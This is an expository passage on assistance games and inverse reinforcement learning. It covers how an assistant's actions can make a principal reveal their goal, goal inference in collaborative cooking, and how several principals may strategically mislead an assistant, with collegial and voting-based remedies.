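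The assistant's actions aren't evidence about the goal, but they affect what the principal does next, and so what evidence there will be. If the assistant unlocks only the door to a corridor that leads to every gem, the principal will walk down it whatever the goal is. If it unlocks two doors on opposite sides of the room, the principal's first step may reveal the goal.

Kleine Büning and colleagues include this in the formula. In their game, the assistant commits to a policy and the principal responds. The probability of the principal's action depends on the goal and the assistant's policy. The formula still has no factor for the assistant's own choice, and the policy only sets the conditions under which the assistant interprets the principal's behaviour.

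Kleine Büning and colleagues assume that the assistant can give the principal's actions any consequences it likes, that the principal responds perfectly, and that the assistant sees the principal's whole policy. Under these assumptions, they prove that for any reward function, there is some policy for the assistant that makes the principal's response reveal the function completely, apart from its scale and an added constant. The right policy depends on the reward function, so the assistant can use it to check a guess but not to find the reward function directly. The first assumption is also very strong, as they acknowledge, because an assistant that opens doors, for example, controls only some of the consequences of the principal's actions.

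Their experiments show that much less control is still useful. In one, the principal moves a cart around a 7 × 7 grid with three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, while the assistant unlocks two doors at a time. Only the principal knows where the rewards are. The advantage over standard IRL held even when the standard method could keep watching the principal under a single policy. It held for both perfect and noisily rational principals, but all of them were simulated.

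*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to cooking, with 30 recipes that share many steps. The robot looks for *critical decision points*, where people with different goals would do different things next. It reaches these points partly by doing the general jobs itself, such as fetching water or a spoon. As those jobs run out, the person has to do something specific to the recipe. The robot updates its belief about the person's goal using only the person's actions.

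In simulation, a meal took an average of 18.7 steps without wasted steps. The cook and this robot needed 0.70 extra steps, compared with 7.0 when the robot tried to gain as much information as possible and 11.0 when it used a version of Bayesian Delegation adapted for taking turns. The simulated cook followed the same recipe models that had supplied the robot's training data, which probably made the cook's goal unusually easy to infer. The trials on a real robot were two case studies in which one of the researchers played the cook.

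An onlooker inferring a team's goal can't influence what the team does, so it must wait until the team's possible goals call for different actions. But it never has to balance learning against helping, as an assistant does. For example, one robot that sought information for its own sake fetched an onion for someone who was making a smoothie.

### When the people want different things

Both kinds of inference assume that there is one goal to find. If an assistant serves several people who disagree, and treats them as if they shared a goal, it may infer one that none of them has. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested extending CIRL to groups with competing objectives. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) does this. In its model, each person has a private reward function, and the assistant tries to maximise the total reward. But each person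 cares only about their own reward, so the players no longer all have the same goal.

When an assistant combines the goals of a team, the members can have a reason to mislead it. Suppose Ana wants the room at 18 degrees and Ben wants it at 22. The assistant watches each of them set the thermostat once, and from then on keeps the room at the average of the two settings. If both are honest, it chooses 20. But if Ana sets 18 and Ben sets 26, the average is 22, which is what Ben wants.

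Ana can exaggerate too. If the dial runs from 10 to 30, they end up at opposite ends and the room is at 20 again, but the assistant can no longer tell what either of them wants. If the dial stops at 26 instead, Ana gets her 18 degrees, but only because Ben has less room to exaggerate. Neither would have a reason to exaggerate to an observer who left the thermostat alone.

Replacing averaging with a better rule would not remove the problem. Fickinger and colleagues treat demonstrations as votes and apply a theorem about voting that Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s. If more than two outcomes are possible and no single person decides, someone's best choice under any deterministic rule will sometimes depend on what the others do. A rule that uses chance avoids this only if it picks at random among rules that each let one person decide or allow only two outcomes. The theorem applies when people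 care much more about what the assistant will do than about the demonstration itself.

A later paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), shows that a computer can quickly work out a misleading demonstration, at least against an assistant that uses maximum entropy IRL. Ben's calculation works in general. A person multiplies the feature counts they want by the number of people, subtracts everyone else's, and finds the path that comes closest to the result.

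Whether a person benefits from giving a misleading demonstration depends on what the other people value. In the first paper's grid experiment, one person valued two features, at 0.9 and 1. That person's best demonstration was honest when the other person valued only the feature valued at 0.9, but misleading when the other person valued only a third feature.

The later paper gives Microsoft's Tay as a real example of people pushing a system with extreme inputs. Tay, a chatbot released in 2016, learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. They had nothing to lose by sending it messages far worse than they would have written elsewhere.

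### Making demonstrations count

The proposed remedy is to learn from behaviour that has consequences for the person. Fickinger and colleagues call such an arrangement *collegial*. Each person now maximises

β × (reward from their own demonstration) + (reward from what the assistant then does)

Here β measures how much the demonstration matters to the person compared with the assistant's action, not how rational the person is. Suppose Ben has to live with his own setting for a while, and his discomfort is how far the temperature is from 22 degrees. Each degree of exaggeration adds β to his discomfort now and takes away half a degree later. If β is more than 1/2, he does best not to exaggerate.

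If all rewards are whole numbers no greater than M and β is greater than M, everyone has a best demonstration that doesn't depend on the others. For other rewards, the threshold for β also depends on the gap between a person's best option and the next best. A small gap raises the threshold, because someone who is nearly indifferent between two options gives up little by pretending to prefer the one they like less.

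A smaller β still helps. With three voters, three options and a simple majority-style vote, the share of possible preferences that give a voter some reason to take account of the others falls from a third when β is 0 to a ninth when β is 1. But in the later paper's grid experiment, the second person became honest only once β was above 100.

That is a serious limit, because a useful assistant usually does far more than the people who instruct it. This imbalance made teaching worthwhile in the office-supplies game, but when several principals disagree, it also means that a principal gives up little by misleading the assistant.

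Even honest demonstrations may not be enough. Three dishes are possible for dinner, and this is what they are worth to Ana and Ben:

| | Curry | Pasta | Stew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If two people each cook their favourite dish, one a curry and the other a stew, the assistant never learns that pasta would be best for the two of them together. With a single principal, it would only have to copy the dish it saw.

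Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a procedure in which the assistant keeps some control during the learning phase. The assistant lets each person choose repeatedly, but carries out a choice only if that person hasn't made it before. People who prefer to get good things sooner will choose the options in order from best to worst, which reveals their whole ranking. An option scores 1 each time someone ranks it first, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. The assistant adds up the scores and picks an option at random, with probability proportional to its total. It also has an even chance of stopping early and picking any option at random.

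In the worst case, the ratio of the best possible total to the expected total grows roughly with the square root of the number of options. At Ana and Ben's dinner, the procedure would choose pasta only about 30 per cent of the time, because it learns the order of their preferences but not how strong they are.
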